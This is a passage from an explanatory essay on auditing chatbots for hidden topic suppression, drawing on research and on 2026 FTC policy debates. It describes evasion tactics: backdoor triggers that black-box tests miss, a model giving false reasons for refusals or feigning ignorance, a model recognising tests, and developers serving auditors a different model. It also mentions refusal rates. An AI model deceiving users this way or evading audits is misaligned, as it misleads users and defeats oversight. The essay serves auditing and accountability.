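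A developer can also make suppression depend on an unusual combination of words. A hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off is called a backdoor, and Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box methods don't reliably detect. Asking more ordinary questions helps little if none contains the trigger. But ordinary users would rarely type the trigger either, unless the developer chose a common one.

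### Suppression that looks like caution or ignorance

A developer could also leave the suppression visible and disguise its purpose. The chatbot might decline to discuss a company's scandal, saying the question is "potentially defamatory", or claim to know nothing about it. Auditors should give little weight to the model's stated reason, because a model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable.

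To disguise the suppression as general caution, the developer has to make the model refuse questions on similar topics too, which makes the product worse. In the earlier double-difference example, the audited model refused 36% of questions on suspected topics and 4% on control topics. To narrow that gap to 5 points without reducing the suppression, the developer would have to raise refusals on control topics to 31%. The model would then refuse nearly a third of customers' questions on topics the developer has no reason to hide.

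False claims of ignorance annoy fewer people, because users don't expect a chatbot to know everything. But the chatbot has to keep feigning ignorance however someone approaches the fact, and auditors can expose it with the earlier tests for hidden knowledge, such as asking it to judge an account of the event.

### Terms that forbid testing

Terms of use that bar automated queries or the publication of test results can deter universities and newspapers from auditing a system, because their lawyers read the terms and a breach could damage their reputations. The terms don't hide suppression from ordinary users. They are also weak evidence that a developer wants to conceal suppression, since it may want to prevent overload or stop competitors from copying its model.

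An auditor can ask for written permission and report a refusal, or ask volunteers to type the questions by hand if the terms of service allow it. Legislators can offer more protection. Cen and Alur point out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to data and systems so they can look for problems regulators may not consider. The act's audit duties cover very large online platforms and search engines, so its usefulness here depends on whether the chatbot being audited counts as one.

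### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that better questions can't make up for an auditor's lack of access. They contrast black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records, including training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

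They argue that a finite number of questions can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee that none exists. An auditor who sees only answers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. This makes it hard to tell whether suppression comes from a list of banned words or from a habit the model may have learned by accident.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with a model that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect and compare answers. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do so, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently. An auditor could use the same method to look for signs that the model recognises a test. Casper and colleagues acknowledge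 that such methods are imperfect and still under study.

The developer's records would probably help most with the question of purpose. Fine-tuning examples, a filter's word list and the messages requesting the filter could show whether a person chose the topic and why. In the Norrbeck case, they could show whether the suppression came from the investor's request or a lawyer's precaution, which no set of the system's answers could do.

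Developers have reason to prefer giving auditors less access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur give better reasons for relying on black-box tests. An answer is definite evidence of what the system did, while a pattern in its weights or training data still needs interpretation. The tests don't reveal trade secrets and cost less than deeper methods, so auditors can repeat them often. They still work after a developer changes how it builds its models, and an auditor can use the same test on different companies' systems.

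The disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and concede that it can't establish a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They doubt only that auditors often need full access to everything used to build a model. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful, and they want auditors to report what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

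Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much more access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical test. The starting hypothesis is what the law presumes, and whoever disputes it has to supply the evidence. For suppression, the presumption might be that a service answers comparable topics equally well, which black-box answers could disprove. To show that the developer suppressed the topic on purpose, the auditor would also need records.

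Deeper access doesn't prevent evasion, because a developer could show auditors a different model from the one it serves to the public. The auditor would still have to compare the two. Deeper access helps with this comparison, because a copy of the model that the auditor controls can serve as the trusted reference that Miao and colleagues' test requires. If the two models behave differently even with the same instructions and settings, the developer would need to explain the difference.

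The usual objection to deeper access is that secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues propose either remote tools that let auditors run their own analyses without being able to copy the weights, or secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare the secure rooms to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. Confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors sign could cover both arrangements. Still, Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires otherwise.

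### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed treating some undisclosed suppression as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, with comments open until July 31. In its press release, the FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a system's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological goals. That would breach Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct.

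According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have long promoted their products as giving the best and most reliable answer possible, so a company misleads users who believe this if it secretly steers its model away from a correct answer. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* quotes the FTC's example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as historical injustices.

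In a summary that Compliance Alliance (2026) reposted, the FTC says a company may avoid deception by describing its model's aims truthfully. The company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

Black-box audits would be more useful if the developer published a list of restricted topics, because an auditor could then test whether the restrictions go further than the list. Systematic gaps on an unlisted topic would contradict the developer's account, even if the auditor couldn't find out who caused them. A vague notice that answers "may be limited for safety" would help much less, because it fits almost any result.

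EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF also warns that the proposal is vague enough to let officials put improper pressure on developers. This is a serious problem for a measure against suppression, because a government could use that pressure to change answers it dislikes. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they expect, but thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual legal analysis.

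In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) objects that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the difference in refusals that the Oversight Board measured. Because the Board couldn't determine the cause of that difference, it asked AI companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect their models' answers. This is narrower than the FTC's proposal, and such disclosure would fill one of the largest gaps in what outsiders can learn.

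In its proposed statement, the FTC also claims that federal law overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict, because that act appears to force companies to alter their models' outputs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On November 29, 2026, the article still described the statement as proposed. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

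Unlike outside auditors, the FTC can demand documents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in a separate investigation of several leading AI companies, which it opened after a series of security breaches by AI agents. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for third-party auditors. But as Baker Botts describes it, those auditors will check the companies' internal controls, which deal with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Nothing in that description requires them to look for topics that a chatbot avoids.
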